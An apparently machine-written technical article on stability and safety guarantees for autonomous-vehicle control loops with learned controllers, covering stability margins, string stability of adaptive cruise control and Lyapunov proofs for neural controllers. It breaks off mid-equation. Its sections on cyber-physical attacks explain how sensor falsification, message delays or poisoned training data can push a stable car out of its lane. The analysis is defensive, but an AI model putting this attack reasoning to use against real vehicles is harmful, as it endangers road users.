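# Control-theoretic guarantees and cyber-physical attacks in autonomous driving with learned controllers

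## The control loops in a driving system and what a guarantee about them says

An automated vehicle drives using a feedback loop. Many times a second, it measures its position and speed, compares them with a planned path, and corrects its steering and acceleration. Engineers use control theory, the mathematics of such loops, to prove, for instance, that a car knocked off its path by a gust returns to it, or that the car never leaves its lane. A statement proved this way is called a guarantee, and it holds only as long as its assumptions about the vehicle, the sensors, the disturbances and the steering program are true.

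Neural networks now do much of what hand-written driving code used to do, and no short formula describes what a network will output for an image it has never received. Attackers can also falsify the data the vehicle acts on. A cyber-physical attack interferes with sensors, messages or software and causes physical motion, in this case a car steering or braking when it should not.

### One cycle of lane keeping

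Control engineers call a car and its motion on the road the plant. The plant's state is the set of numbers that, together with future commands and disturbances, determines how it will move next. For lane keeping on a motorway, four numbers describe most of what matters: the car's sideways offset from the lane centre, its heading relative to the lane, and the rates at which these two change. The controller turns measurements, such as those from a camera behind the windscreen, into steering and pedal commands. A learned controller, usually a neural network, is trained on data.

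Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, describe the plant by the equation

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + B uₜ + wₜ

where xₜ is the state at time step t, uₜ the command and wₜ a disturbance such as wind. The function f gives the motion that would follow without any command, and the matrix B translates the command into a change of state.

The cycle starts with an image, zₜ = G(xₜ), where G is the process by which the road, its paint and the car's position produce pixels. Nobody has a formula for G. A perception network P reduces the image to a few numbers, P(zₜ) = C xₜ + vₜ. The matrix C selects the part of the state that can be seen in the image, such as offset and heading, and vₜ is the perception error. Other instruments, such as the inertial sensors that measure turning and acceleration, add noisy measurements.

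The system then produces a plan, usually a trajectory that gives the car's intended positions and speeds over the next few seconds. A tracking controller compares the plan with the measured state and computes the steering. *MPC Lateral Controller*, a design document from the Autoware Foundation, describes a conventional tracking controller in an open-source driving system. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which simulates the path that a series of steering commands would produce and solves an optimisation problem to find the best series. The simulation uses a bicycle model, which treats each pair of front and rear wheels as a single wheel. One version of the model includes steering lag.

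The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Lateral Control* page describes a vehicle whose computer sends a desired steering angle over the CAN bus, the shared wiring on which a car's electronic units exchange messages. The power steering then runs its own smaller loop to bring the wheels to that angle. As the car turns, the view through the windscreen changes, and the camera captures it in the next picture. A parallel loop controls the accelerator and brake to hold a speed or a gap to the car ahead.

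A driving system's control loop acts with a delay. openpilot, a driver-assistance system that comma.ai sells for fitting to ordinary cars, runs its driving network 20 times a second, according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025). A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 1.5 metres between runs. Processing latency, the delay of the steering actuator and the lag of the steering response further delay the effect of each command. comma.ai found that the total delay varies even between cars of the same model, and wrote a program that learns it for each car on the road. A correction that arrives too late can push the car the wrong way. A loop's stability margin is the amount of extra delay, or of extra steering strength, that it tolerates before it becomes unstable.

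Feedback also changes how much harm a perception error can do. An error in the offset estimated from one image moves the car, and the next image is taken from its new position, so a small error that always points the same way can do more harm than a large intermittent one. Other drivers' actions are also part of the loop. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying recorded traffic is therefore a poor test, because the recorded cars do not respond to anything the tested car does.

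### Modular and end-to-end designs

Khazraei and colleagues distinguish two ways of putting a network into this cycle. A modular system extracts part of the state from the images, combines it with other measurements and passes the result to a classical feedback controller. An end-to-end system maps images zₜ and other measurements yₜ directly to commands uₜ = π(zₜ, yₜ), where π is the network. Developers train π to imitate good driving or to maximise a reward. In a common compromise between the two, the network outputs a trajectory and a conventional controller tracks it.

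The modular design is attractive for proofs because the controller is a known formula and the part that nobody can write down is confined to the perception error vₜ, which an engineer can try to bound. An end-to-end design, which maps pixels directly to steering, has no intermediate quantity to compare with the truth. Khazraei and colleagues still define stability for such a loop, for any π, but checking it for a particular large network is much harder than defining it.

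The label "end-to-end" obscures some of this structure. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, points out that the term describes a training method, in which error signals pass back through the entire network, and that a network with separate modules can be trained this way too. Waymo's own driving system is an example. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a decoder that produces trajectories. Training signals pass through the whole system, but it also outputs objects and road elements explicitly, so that software can check them while the car drives.

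A separate layer on board then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this arrangement non-negotiable and rejects networks that go straight from pixels to steering. The layer does much the same job as a safety filter, which in control engineering is a component that changes a proposed action as little as possible to keep the vehicle within safe states. But Waymo also describes the layer as AI-based, and neither post specifies the disturbances or starting states for which it is sure to work, so the posts establish an architecture but not a guarantee.

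Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice-president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns of competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems. Tesla is the best-known company to use one. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla replaced hand-written rules with an end-to-end network for city driving and then, in September 2024, for motorways. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work at Tesla, explained the change at a conference covered by Understanding AI. He said the explicit, modular approach was much easier to debug, but human values proved very hard to write as code.

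openpilot has moved in the same direction by steps, which comma.ai recounts in the notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026). Since 2021 its driving models have not used lane lines. In 2025 a learned planner replaced the hand-coded MPC, and the 2026 release trains the driving policy entirely inside a learned simulator. The network still predicts lane lines and road edges, though only for display. Even here a conventional stage survives at the end of the chain, since on many cars a torque controller turns the desired sideways acceleration into a force on the steering. End-to-end control of speed was still an optional "Experimental" mode in *openpilot 0.10*, and the following version keeps a conventional alternative beside it.

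Other developers pair the two approaches. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end AI system for the core driving task in parallel with a classical safety system. NVIDIA elsewhere describes this design as redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. Wayve, a British company, presents its driver as a single network, but Understanding AI noticed that its diagram also shows a "safety expert sub-system". The designs on the road in 2025 and 2026 are therefore mostly mixtures, and anyone offering a proof about one of them has to specify which component it covers.

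### What a guarantee contains

Guarantees about these loops have the same form: if the plant obeys a specified model, then its motion has a specified property from every starting state in a specified region and under every disturbance and model error in a specified set, called the uncertainty set. A guarantee is definite only if the model, region, uncertainty set and property are all specified.

Khazraei and colleagues supply an instance. Their property is exponential stability on a region D: there are numbers M > 0 and α between 0 and 1 such that

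‖xₜ‖ ≤ M αᵗ ‖x₀‖

for every starting state x₀ in D and every later step t. The bars measure the size of the state, so zero means a car in the lane centre and pointing straight ahead. The deviation shrinks at least as fast as αᵗ. All the starting states from which the loop does return to its target form its region of attraction, and D lies inside it.

The uncertainty set here is almost empty, because the property is stated for a loop without wind or sensor noise. The full model includes Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. With that noise, a guarantee of never leaving a bounded region can hold only with some probability over some stretch of time. A separate premise bounds the camera's perception error, ‖vₜ‖ ≤ γ, while the state stays within a given distance of the normal operating point, where the training images are dense. Farther out, nothing limits the error.

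Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, a quantity that behaves like stored energy. Suppose that V(x) lies between c₁‖x‖² and c₂‖x‖² and falls by at least c₃‖x‖² at each step. As long as the state stays where these assumptions hold, each step multiplies V by at most 1 − c₃/c₂, so after t steps ‖xₜ‖² is at most (c₂/c₁)(1 − c₃/c₂)ᵗ‖x₀‖². This is the inequality above with M = √(c₂/c₁) and α = √(1 − c₃/c₂). Checking that V falls requires a model to compute the next state. El Mabsout (2022) makes the general point in *Survey on safe robot control via learning* that the model must be accurate enough to support the claim, using a car's brake controller as an example of a system that needs verification.

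Training can imitate part of this. According to the notes for *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai trains openpilot's policy with lag, errors in lag compensation, and noise in steering, gas and brake. It considers the noise essential to robust driving. These disturbances resemble an uncertainty set, but the policy is trained only on samples from it. A guarantee needs an argument that covers every combination in the set, including those that never occurred in a simulated drive.

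### Stability and safety

A guarantee usually covers either stability or safety. Stability means that the car returns to its path. Safety means that the car never leaves the safe set, such as the states in which it is inside its lane with an adequate gap ahead. El Mabsout explains the difference with an oven, which is stable if the temperature settles at the desired 200 °F and safe if the temperature never reaches 400 °F.

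Neither property implies the other. For example, a stable steering loop can still let a car leave its lane. Suppose a centred car has 0.8 metres between its side and the line, and the steering makes its offset y from the lane centre obey y″ = −2ωy′ − ω²y, where ω sets how quickly the car responds. Every solution of this equation decays exponentially to zero, so the loop is stable for any positive ω. If the car starts in the lane centre at 25 metres per second, pointing 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the left, it initially drifts sideways at 1.25 metres per second, and its offset peaks at 1.25/(2.718 ω) metres. With ω = 1 per second, the peak is 0.46 metres and the car stays in its lane. With ω = 0.5 per second, the peak is 0.92 metres, two seconds after the start. The car crosses the line by 12 centimetres and then returns smoothly to the centre, as stability guarantees.

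A controller can also be safe without being stable. For example, a controller on the same car might leave the steering alone until the offset reaches 0.5 metres and then turn the car gently back. If the drift is slow enough, the car never touches a line, but it keeps wandering from side to side and never settles.

Stability and safety are connected. An unstable loop whose swings keep growing will eventually take the car out of any lane, so engineers often treat stability as a safety requirement. The constant M in the stability inequality limits how far the deviation can grow before it shrinks. The stability proof therefore also proves safety, but only for starting states x₀ close enough to the centre that the ball of radius M‖x₀‖ around it lies inside the safe set.

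### Where an attacker can enter

Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* that the usual picture of a vehicle as a sense-plan-act loop leaves out important parts of the attack surface. They add the environment on either side of the loop and the middleware, which is the software that carries data between programs and schedules their work. The table follows the same idea and lists the actuator and the training data as separate entry points.

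| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Part of the guarantee it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | The road, signs or objects in view | Perception error bound |
| Sensor | The measurement itself | Noise limits in the uncertainty set; perception error bound |
| In-vehicle or radio link | The content or timing of messages | Uncertainty set; the delay in the model |
| Software | The running controller, or its schedule | Model of the closed loop |
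| Actuator | The force that a command produces | Model of the plant |
| Training data | The network, or a plant model fitted to data | Controller and model, before any proof begins |

Curran and colleagues call an attack through the scene indirect and an attack on the sensor direct. Altering road markings is an indirect attack because the camera still works correctly, but the network receives an image of a road unlike those for which the error bound was established. In the notation above, the attacker has changed G. Aiming a laser at a lidar is a direct attack, since it changes the measurement without changing the scene.

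A false value has the same effect on the control loop whether it originates in the sensor or on the wire behind it, so Khazraei and colleagues use one model for both. They also warn against treating an attack as slightly larger noise. Much research on fooling neural networks limits the attacker to small changes in the image, but an attacker who controls a sensor has no such limit and may do best with a falsification that grows gradually. Widening the uncertainty set a little therefore does not cover such attacks. The usual extra defence is an anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when measurements do not fit the expected behaviour of the plant.

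Links carry commands as well as measurements. Steering commands travel over the CAN bus, and in some following systems a radio message reports the speed of the car ahead. An attacker who delays messages without falsifying them still reduces the stability margin.

Software problems can leave the car running a different controller from the one the proof covers. Curran and colleagues point to programs that hold more permissions than their task needs, which an intruder can use to reach functions that should be off limits. A correct command that misses its deadline also makes the control loop differ from the one in the proof.

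A limit close to the actuator contains some of this damage. When comma.ai added support for Tesla cars in *openpilot 0.9.9*, it redesigned the safety code for steering by angle so that, on those cars, the same limits on sideways acceleration and its rate of change apply at all speeds. It planned to do the same for its other angle-steered cars later. Such a cap works no matter why a command is wrong, unless the attacker has bypassed it. The cap alone cannot keep the car in its lane, because a car with a steady sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared moves 0.8 metres sideways in about 1.3 seconds.

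Training data are the only entry point that an attacker can use long before the drive. comma.ai trained the simulator in *openpilot 0.11* on 2.5 million minutes of driving video from a fleet whose owners upload their drives, and Waymo feeds its driverless miles back into training. Neither company reports tampering. But an engineer may also use data from the same source to fit the plant model or estimate the perception error bound, in which case corrupted data could compromise both the controller and the evidence for its guarantee.

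If an attack breaks an assumption of the proof, the guarantee no longer applies, but the car may still stay in its lane. Curran and colleagues found that studies of attacks on perception often examine only the first effect, such as a misread object, and rarely establish whether the vehicle then does anything dangerous, or in how wide a range of situations. They also found few provable defences.

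## Stability margins and robustness analysis of steering and following loops

A guarantee needs an uncertainty set, and a stability margin is a simple way to specify one. The margin is how much the real car may differ from the model used to design the controller. An attacker who delays messages or distorts measurements also makes the loop differ from its model, so margins apply to some attacks, but they do not protect against a constant error in the measured position.

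### Gain, phase and delay margins

Stability margins are defined by how a loop responds to sine waves. To describe this response, we can cut the loop at the steering command and feed in a sine wave of frequency ω, in radians per second (one cycle per second is 6.28 rad/s). The wave passes through the steering, the car, the sensors and the controller before returning to the cut. The ratio of the returning wave's height to the original's is the loop's gain at that frequency, and the shift in its position in the cycle is the phase. The loop transfer function L(jω) is a complex number whose length is the gain and whose angle is the phase. Because the controller acts against errors, the returning wave re-enters the loop with its sign reversed. If L(jω) = −1 at some frequency, the reversed wave is identical to the original and sustains itself, which puts the loop on the border between stability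 and instability.

Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, represent the difference between the model and the real system by a factor f that multiplies L. A loop that is stable at f = 1 reaches the stability boundary when 1 + f L(jω) = 0 at some frequency. If f is a positive real number, only the gain changes, and the gain margin is the range of f around 1 in which the loop stays stable. If f = e^(−jφ), only the phase changes, and the phase margin is the smallest φ that destabilises the loop. In their example, L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10) with s = jω, the loop stays stable until its gain grows 3.6-fold or its phase lag increases by 29.1 degrees. Boyali, Mita and John (2018), in *A Tutorial On Autonomous Vehicle Steering Controller Design, Simulation and Implementation*, give the usual rule of thumb as a gain margin above 2 and a phase margin above 30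 degrees, so the example falls just short on phase.

A delay of τ seconds adds a phase lag of ωτ radians at frequency ω without changing the gain. This lag matters most at the crossover frequency, where the gain equals one, so the delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency. If the gain equals one at several frequencies, the delay margin is the smallest of these quotients. With a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians), a loop tolerates about 0.39 seconds of added delay if its crossover frequency is 2 rad/s, but only about 0.20 seconds if it is 4 rad/s.

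Quicker steering reduces the tolerance for delay. In the earlier example, the car starts in the lane centre at 25 metres per second, pointing 0.05 radians to the left, and its steering makes its offset y obey y″ = −2qy′ − q²y, where q is the quickness previously written as ω. The loop transfer function is (2qs + q²)/s². The phase margin is 76 degrees for every q, but the crossover frequency is 2.06q, so the delay margin is 0.65/q seconds.

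| Quickness q (per second) | Largest drift without delay | Crossover frequency | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 m | 1.0 rad/s | 1.29 s |
| 1 | 0.46 m | 2.1 rad/s | 0.65 s |
| 2 | 0.23 m | 4.1 rad/s | 0.32 s |
| 4 | 0.11 m | 8.2 rad/s | 0.16 s |

Doubling q halves both the drift and the tolerable delay. The model omits tyre slip and steering lag, which also add phase lag, so a real car has a smaller margin than the last column shows.

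### Perception latency

In *PLM-Net*, Khalil and Kwon (2024) define perception latency as the total delay from image to steering. They treat the actuator's part as constant, while the computing time varies with the scene. Earlier work they review puts steering lag at 200 milliseconds, and vision and communication delays for remotely operated or networked vehicles at 100 to 350 milliseconds. A 200-millisecond delay adds 23 degrees of phase lag at a crossover of 2 rad/s and 46 degrees at 4 rad/s. The larger lag would exhaust a 45-degree margin unless the designer had already included the delay in the model, in which case the delay margin covers only additional delay.

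Khalil and Kwon describe how a car that steers by old images goes straight on for a moment at the first curve, then corrects for a position it has already left, and is still zigzagging on the next straight. They add a network that predicts the right steering for several latencies and interpolates between them. In simulation at fixed speed, this reduced the mean steering error by up to 62 percent for constant latency and 78 percent for varying latency. The method needs a correct reading of the current latency, so falsified time stamps could cause it to steer wrongly.

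Nobody has a formula for L for a large end-to-end network, so the tolerable delay has to be found by experiment. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) delayed the commands of a camera-based network as it drove through two towns in the CARLA simulator, with 12 runs per configuration. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, at least 11 of the 12 runs finished the route. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds, and at 200 milliseconds at most one run in 12 finished. A delay margin would lead one to expect such an abrupt decline, but the stated delays understate the effective ones, because from 100 milliseconds upwards Weng and Yun lengthened the interval between commands along with the delay. A command that stays in force for an interval is on average half an interval older than a fresh one, so the 150-millisecond setting acts more like 225 milliseconds.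 Collisions also depend on traffic, and 12 runs is a small sample.

A controller can update steering quickly even when the perception network is slow. *Beyond Planning* (2026) compares two ways of running the same driving network in simulation with 0.1 seconds of latency. When the steering command stayed frozen between perception results, driving collapsed at 5 results per second. The driving score hardly changed when a fast inner path, taking less than half a millisecond, kept updating the command.

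### Joint changes and the disk margin

A real car differs from its model in gain and phase at the same time. On a slippery road, for example, the tyres produce less force for the same steering angle, while the computer may also add delay. Separate gain and phase margins do not cover such combined changes. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop that has a phase margin of 45 degrees and tolerates gains from 0.2 to 2.1 times the nominal value. These margins satisfy the rule of thumb, but a small simultaneous change in gain and phase makes the loop unstable.

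As the frequency rises, L(jω) traces a curve in the complex plane. The gain margin checks this curve only where it crosses the real axis, and the phase margin only where it crosses the unit circle. Between those points, the curve in the example passes close to −1, so small simultaneous changes in gain and phase put it on −1. Seiler and colleagues think that controllers designed by hand were usually too simple to have this problem. However, automatic optimisation over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while reducing the tolerance for simultaneous changes. Neural networks are a very rich class, so Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, train them to satisfy a disk margin instead of the separate margins that aviation regulators use.

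The disk margin allows every complex factor of the form

f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), with |δ| < α,

where δ is itself complex. The margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for all these factors. Setting δ to −α and α gives the gain range that a disk margin guarantees:

(2 − α)/(2 + α) < gain < (2 + α)/(2 − α).

The same α guarantees a phase margin of at least 2 arctan(α/2). For example, a disk margin of 2/3 allows the gain to halve or double, or the phase to shift by 37 degrees. These limits assume that the gain can rise and fall by the same factor. A skew parameter σ allows for uneven changes, and the lower and upper gain limits become (2 − α(1 − σ))/(2 + α(1 + σ)) and (2 + α(1 − σ))/(2 − α(1 + σ)).

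The sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) describes how much of a disturbance remains after feedback, and T = L/(1 + L) describes how the car follows its reference. The balanced disk margin α is one divided by the peak of |S − T|/2 over all frequencies. For the example with the 3.6-fold gain margin, the peak is 2.18 and α is 0.46, which guarantees stability only for gain factors between 0.63 and 1.59. Seiler and colleagues also compute a change on the edge of the disk that destabilises the loop, f = 1.128 − 0.483j. This change combines 23 percent more gain with 23 degrees more phase lag, and the loop stays stable under either one alone.

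Testing one channel at a time hides a similar weakness. In a simplified model of a spinning satellite with two controls, each control on its own tolerates any positive gain and has a phase margin of 90 degrees, but multiplying one by 0.9 and the other by 1.1 destabilises the satellite. A disk margin that varies both channels independently reveals this weakness, with a value of about 0.1. A car's response to steering depends on its speed, so separate margins for the steering and speed loops may also overstate its robustness.

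A fixed phase margin requirement, such as 45 degrees, is only as reliable as the model used to calculate the margin. Models usually fit worse at high frequencies, as Seiler and colleagues illustrate with measurements on many hard disk drives, so a fast loop needs larger margins.

### The small-gain theorem

The formula for the disk margin comes from a variant of the small-gain theorem, which guarantees that two stable systems feeding each other form a stable loop if the product of their gains is less than one. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal, where a signal's size is the square root of its squared value summed over time. The loop is stable because a disturbance shrinks on each trip around it, so the sum of all its trips is a geometric series with a finite total.

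To apply the theorem, an engineer puts the known parts of the loop in one block, M, and the unknown parts in another, Δ. For the balanced disk margin, M is (S − T)/2 and Δ is the unknown δ. The loop can reach the border of instability only if δM = 1 at some frequency, which cannot happen if |δ||M| < 1 at every frequency. If |δ| can be as large as 1 divided by the peak of |M|, some δ destabilises the loop, so the margin is exact for this kind of change.

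Junnarkar and colleagues extend the disk margin from fixed numbers to any unknown block whose gain stays below α, including nonlinear and time-varying blocks. This matters for security because an attacker has no reason to keep a distortion constant. But the theorem uses only the block's size and ignores its phase, so its guarantee excludes many harmless changes.

### Following loops and string stability

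Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a gap to the car ahead, usually a constant time gap, so the distance grows with speed. A line of cars can be unstable even if each car is stable by itself, meaning that it settles at the right gap behind a leader driving at a steady speed. The line is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car. For identical cars, let G(jω) be the factor that multiplies a speed oscillation of frequency ω from one car to the next. After n cars the factor is G(jω)ⁿ, so string stability requires |G(jω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency.

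Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe a follower by

v′ = k₁(s − η − hv) + k₂(vₗ − v),

where v is its speed, vₗ the speed of the car ahead, s the gap, η the gap at standstill and h the time gap. They also add a sensing delay. Without the delay, the general condition in Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, reduces for this model to

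k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2.

A longer time gap or a firmer response to speed differences therefore helps.

Gunter and colleagues fitted the model to more than 1,200 miles of driving with seven car models from 2018, each at its shortest and longest gap setting. All 14 settings were string unstable. The fitted delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds. With the fitted values, the left side of the condition lies between 0.30 and 0.90, so these cars respond too softly and would amplify some waves even if their sensors had no delay. In 2025, Korbmacher and colleagues found that commercial ACC was still not string stable, which they attribute to manufacturers' preference for comfort and smooth driving.

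Gunter and colleagues confirmed the finding for one car model in a test with eight real cars. The first car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. By the last car, the 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph, and that car's ACC switched off because the car had fallen below the system's minimum speed. The dip grew by an average of 23 percent per follower.

Nobody attacked these cars, but a follower responds to the reported speed of the car ahead whether or not the report is true. Suppose a false radar reading or radio message makes one car slow by 2 mph. If the slowdown grows by 23 percent per car, the tenth car behind it slows by about 15 mph. If each car passes on only 90 percent of the slowdown, the tenth slows by 0.7 mph. The duration of the falsification also matters. In the fitted model of the car from the eight-car test, at its shortest gap setting, a speed wave with a period of about 35 seconds grows by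 28 percent per car, while one with a period of about 6 seconds shrinks to a third. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that lines of moderate length can damp some disturbances even when the ACC is string unstable.

Whether string stability covers a false message in the middle of a line of cars depends on how it is defined. *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) explains that the strong version requires every car to reduce the disturbance, while a weak version lets it grow inside the line as long as it has died down by the end. The weak version therefore guarantees little for a car just behind the point where the false message enters. The definition in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) fits this case better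 because it lets disturbances enter at any car and requires bounds that do not depend on the length of the line. Even string stability does not rule out a collision, because a disturbance that shrinks from car to car may still be larger than the first gap. *On stochastic string stability with applications to platooning over additive noise channels* (2024) states that its own definition does not rule out collisions either.

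Some designers deliberately give up string stability. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) prioritises small gaps, even though overshoots are expected to grow along the platoon. It simulates 30 vehicles to find where this growth reaches physical limits, which gives a maximum platoon length. This maximum applies to the simulated manoeuvres, but an attacker can choose a harsher one.

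### A stable loop follows a false position

Suppose an attacker adds an error a to the measured offset, so that the controller receives x + a while the true offset is x. With the reference r, which is zero in the lane centre, the loop gives

x = L(r − x − a).

Collecting the terms in x gives (1 + L)x = L(r − a), and therefore

x = T(r − a).

The error a enters alongside the reference r and does not appear in L or T, so it leaves the loop's stability and all its margins unchanged. At low frequencies L is large and T is close to 1. In a steering loop, heading integrates steering and offset integrates heading, so L grows without limit as the frequency approaches zero, and T equals 1 for a constant error. With r = 0, the car therefore settles at x = −a.

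A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres of clearance on each side. A measurement error of 0.9 metres therefore puts it 5 centimetres over the line without changing any stability margin. At that position the measured offset is x + a = 0, so the controller detects no offset to correct.

Tuning cannot make a steering loop reject slow gusts without also making it follow slow measurement errors. A gust that would push the car sideways by d without feedback pushes it by Sd with feedback, so a good steering loop keeps the sensitivity S small at low frequencies. But S + T = 1 at every frequency, where T determines how closely the car follows measurement errors, so T is close to 1 when S is small. A designer can stop the loop from responding to slow measurement errors only by also stopping it from responding to real deviations at the same frequencies.

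Margins limit how much the loop amplifies an error. For the lane-keeping loop in the table, |T| peaks at 1.15 at a frequency of 0.71q. If the controller also derives the sideways speed from the false position, an error that swings by 0.74 metres at this frequency moves the car by 0.85 metres. In general, |T| cannot exceed 1/α + 1/2, so a large disk margin keeps the amplification low, but it does not limit a itself.

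An error in the steering command is different because the sensor readings are still correct and the loop counteracts the error. In the lane-keeping example, a false command that adds a sideways acceleration of b leaves a lasting offset of b/q². With b = 0.5 metres per second squared, this is 0.5 metres at q = 1 and 0.13 metres at q = 2. Feedback may still act too weakly or too late. In *Beyond Planning*, the car collided after about 6.3 seconds under one of five controllers when tested with a constant steering bias during a left turn at night.

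### Attacks that change the loop

The derivation assumes that the attacker chooses a without regard to x. If the falsification depends on the state of the car, it becomes part of the loop and can make it unstable. Margins do help in this case. The simplest example is scaling, where the controller receives κx and L is multiplied by κ. A loop with a disk margin of 0.46 remains stable for any constant κ between 0.63 and 1.59. No gain margin covers a negative κ, which makes the car steer away from the centre.

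The small-gain theorem gives a bound for more complicated falsifications. The loop stays stable if the added error is at most a fraction g of the true offset, in the sense of gain defined above, and g times the peak of |T| is less than one. The lane-keeping loop thus tolerates falsifications of up to 87 percent of the true offset, even if the attacker varies them over time.

The car may leave its lane even if the loop is stable. At q = 1, suppose the attacker reports only a fifth of the true offset and sideways speed, a falsification of 80 percent. The loop stays stable, as the bound guarantees, but the car that started at an angle of 0.05 radians drifts 1.6 metres from the centre instead of 0.46 and crosses the lane line.

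The loop stays stable under a constant added delay shorter than the delay margin, but varying delays need a stricter limit. A measurement that is τ seconds old differs from the current value by the distance the car has moved sideways since then. The small-gain theorem can treat this difference as the output of an unknown block driven by the car's sideways speed. The loop is stable if the longest delay times the peak of ω|T| is less than one. For the lane-keeping loop this peak is 2q, so at q = 1 the limit is 0.5 seconds for delays that vary in any way, compared with 0.65 seconds for a constant delay. Varying delays whose maximum falls between these two values may or may not cause instability, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition.

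If the controller keeps using the last measurement when data are lost, the loss acts as a delay that grows until the next measurement arrives. At 20 images per second and with no other delay, the lane-keeping loop at q = 1 stays stable even if up to eight consecutive images are lost repeatedly. If the images stop altogether, there is no feedback, so the closed-loop margin no longer applies.

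## Stability proofs for neural network controllers

The margins in the previous section come from a loop transfer function, which a neural network controller does not have because it is nonlinear. But a small trained network is a known formula with fixed weights, and its only nonlinear parts are its activation functions, simple curves such as tanh that each neuron applies to a weighted sum of its inputs. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) uses this structure to prove that a simulated car with a neural steering controller returns to its path. The network has 64 neurons and receives the car's exact state. Methods that prove other properties also work mainly with small networks and a known state.

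### Separating and bounding the activation functions

Yin and colleagues start with a linear plant,

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),

where x is the state, u the command and k counts time steps. They collect the inputs of all the network's activation functions in a vector v and the outputs in a vector w. The rest of the network only multiplies by weights and adds constants called biases, so a single matrix N describes it:

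(u, v) = N (x, w, 1), with w = φ(v).

Here φ applies the activation function to each entry of v separately. The loop is now a linear system connected to a set of scalar functions, much as the known block M is connected to the unknown block Δ in the small-gain theorem.

The proof does not use the exact curves, only bounds on them. A curve φ lies in the sector [c, d] if its graph runs between the straight lines through the origin with slopes c and d, which means that

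(φ(v) − cv)(dv − φ(v)) ≥ 0.

The sector [0, 1] contains tanh for every input, but it is too wide for lane keeping because it also contains the zero function, which corresponds to a network that never steers. An unsteered car does not return to its lane, so no stability proof can cover the whole sector.

A narrower range of inputs gives a narrower sector. If v stays between −r and r, tanh lies in the sector [tanh(r)/r, 1], which is [0.90, 1] for r = 0.6 and [0.63, 1] for r = 1.4. The engineer chooses r for the first layer, computes the range of that layer's outputs, and carries the ranges forward through the weights to get a sector for every later neuron. If the loop comes to rest at a state other than zero, the engineer centres the sectors there.

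A one-state plant with a one-neuron controller shows how such a bound leads to a proof. Let x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), with u = −1.5 tanh(x). For |x| ≤ 1, tanh(x) equals sx for some s between 0.76 and 1. The next state is (1 − 1.5s)x, which lies between −0.5x and −0.14x. The state's magnitude therefore shrinks by at least half at every step and stays where the bound holds, so the state converges to zero from any start between −1 and 1.

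### The Lyapunov condition

With more states and neurons, a computer has to search for the proof. For a loop that rests at zero, Yin and colleagues use the Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, and the computer searches for a P that makes V fall at every step inside it.

For neuron i, let Sᵢ = (wᵢ − cᵢvᵢ)(dᵢvᵢ − wᵢ), which is never negative while the sector bound holds. The condition is

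V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + λ₁S₁ + … + λₙSₙ < 0

for all x and w that are not both zero, with weights λᵢ ≥ 0 that the computer may choose. The real network's Sᵢ are not negative, so V must fall for the real network. The left side is quadratic in x and w, so the condition requires one symmetric matrix to have only negative eigenvalues. The entries of that matrix depend linearly on P and the weights.

A further condition keeps the ellipsoid inside the region where the sectors hold. For each first-layer neuron, with its weights in the row Wᵢ,

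Wᵢ P⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ ≤ r².

Under these conditions, if the state is in the ellipsoid, the first-layer inputs stay within r and the sector bounds hold. V then decreases, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid. By induction, the state stays in the ellipsoid and converges to the target, so the ellipsoid is a certified part of the region of attraction.

Finding P and the weights is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose constraints limit the eigenvalues of matrices. Such problems are convex, so any local optimum is also global. Yin and colleagues minimise the trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries, to make the ellipsoid large. They suggest repeating the search for several values of r, because a small r gives tight sectors but confines the ellipsoid to a small region.

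Real cars differ from the linear model, so a second theorem adds an unknown block with input p and output q. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) describes the block by an inequality on its signals, summed over time. For a block whose gain is at most 0.1, the inequality is

Σ (0.01 p(k)² − q(k)²) ≥ 0,

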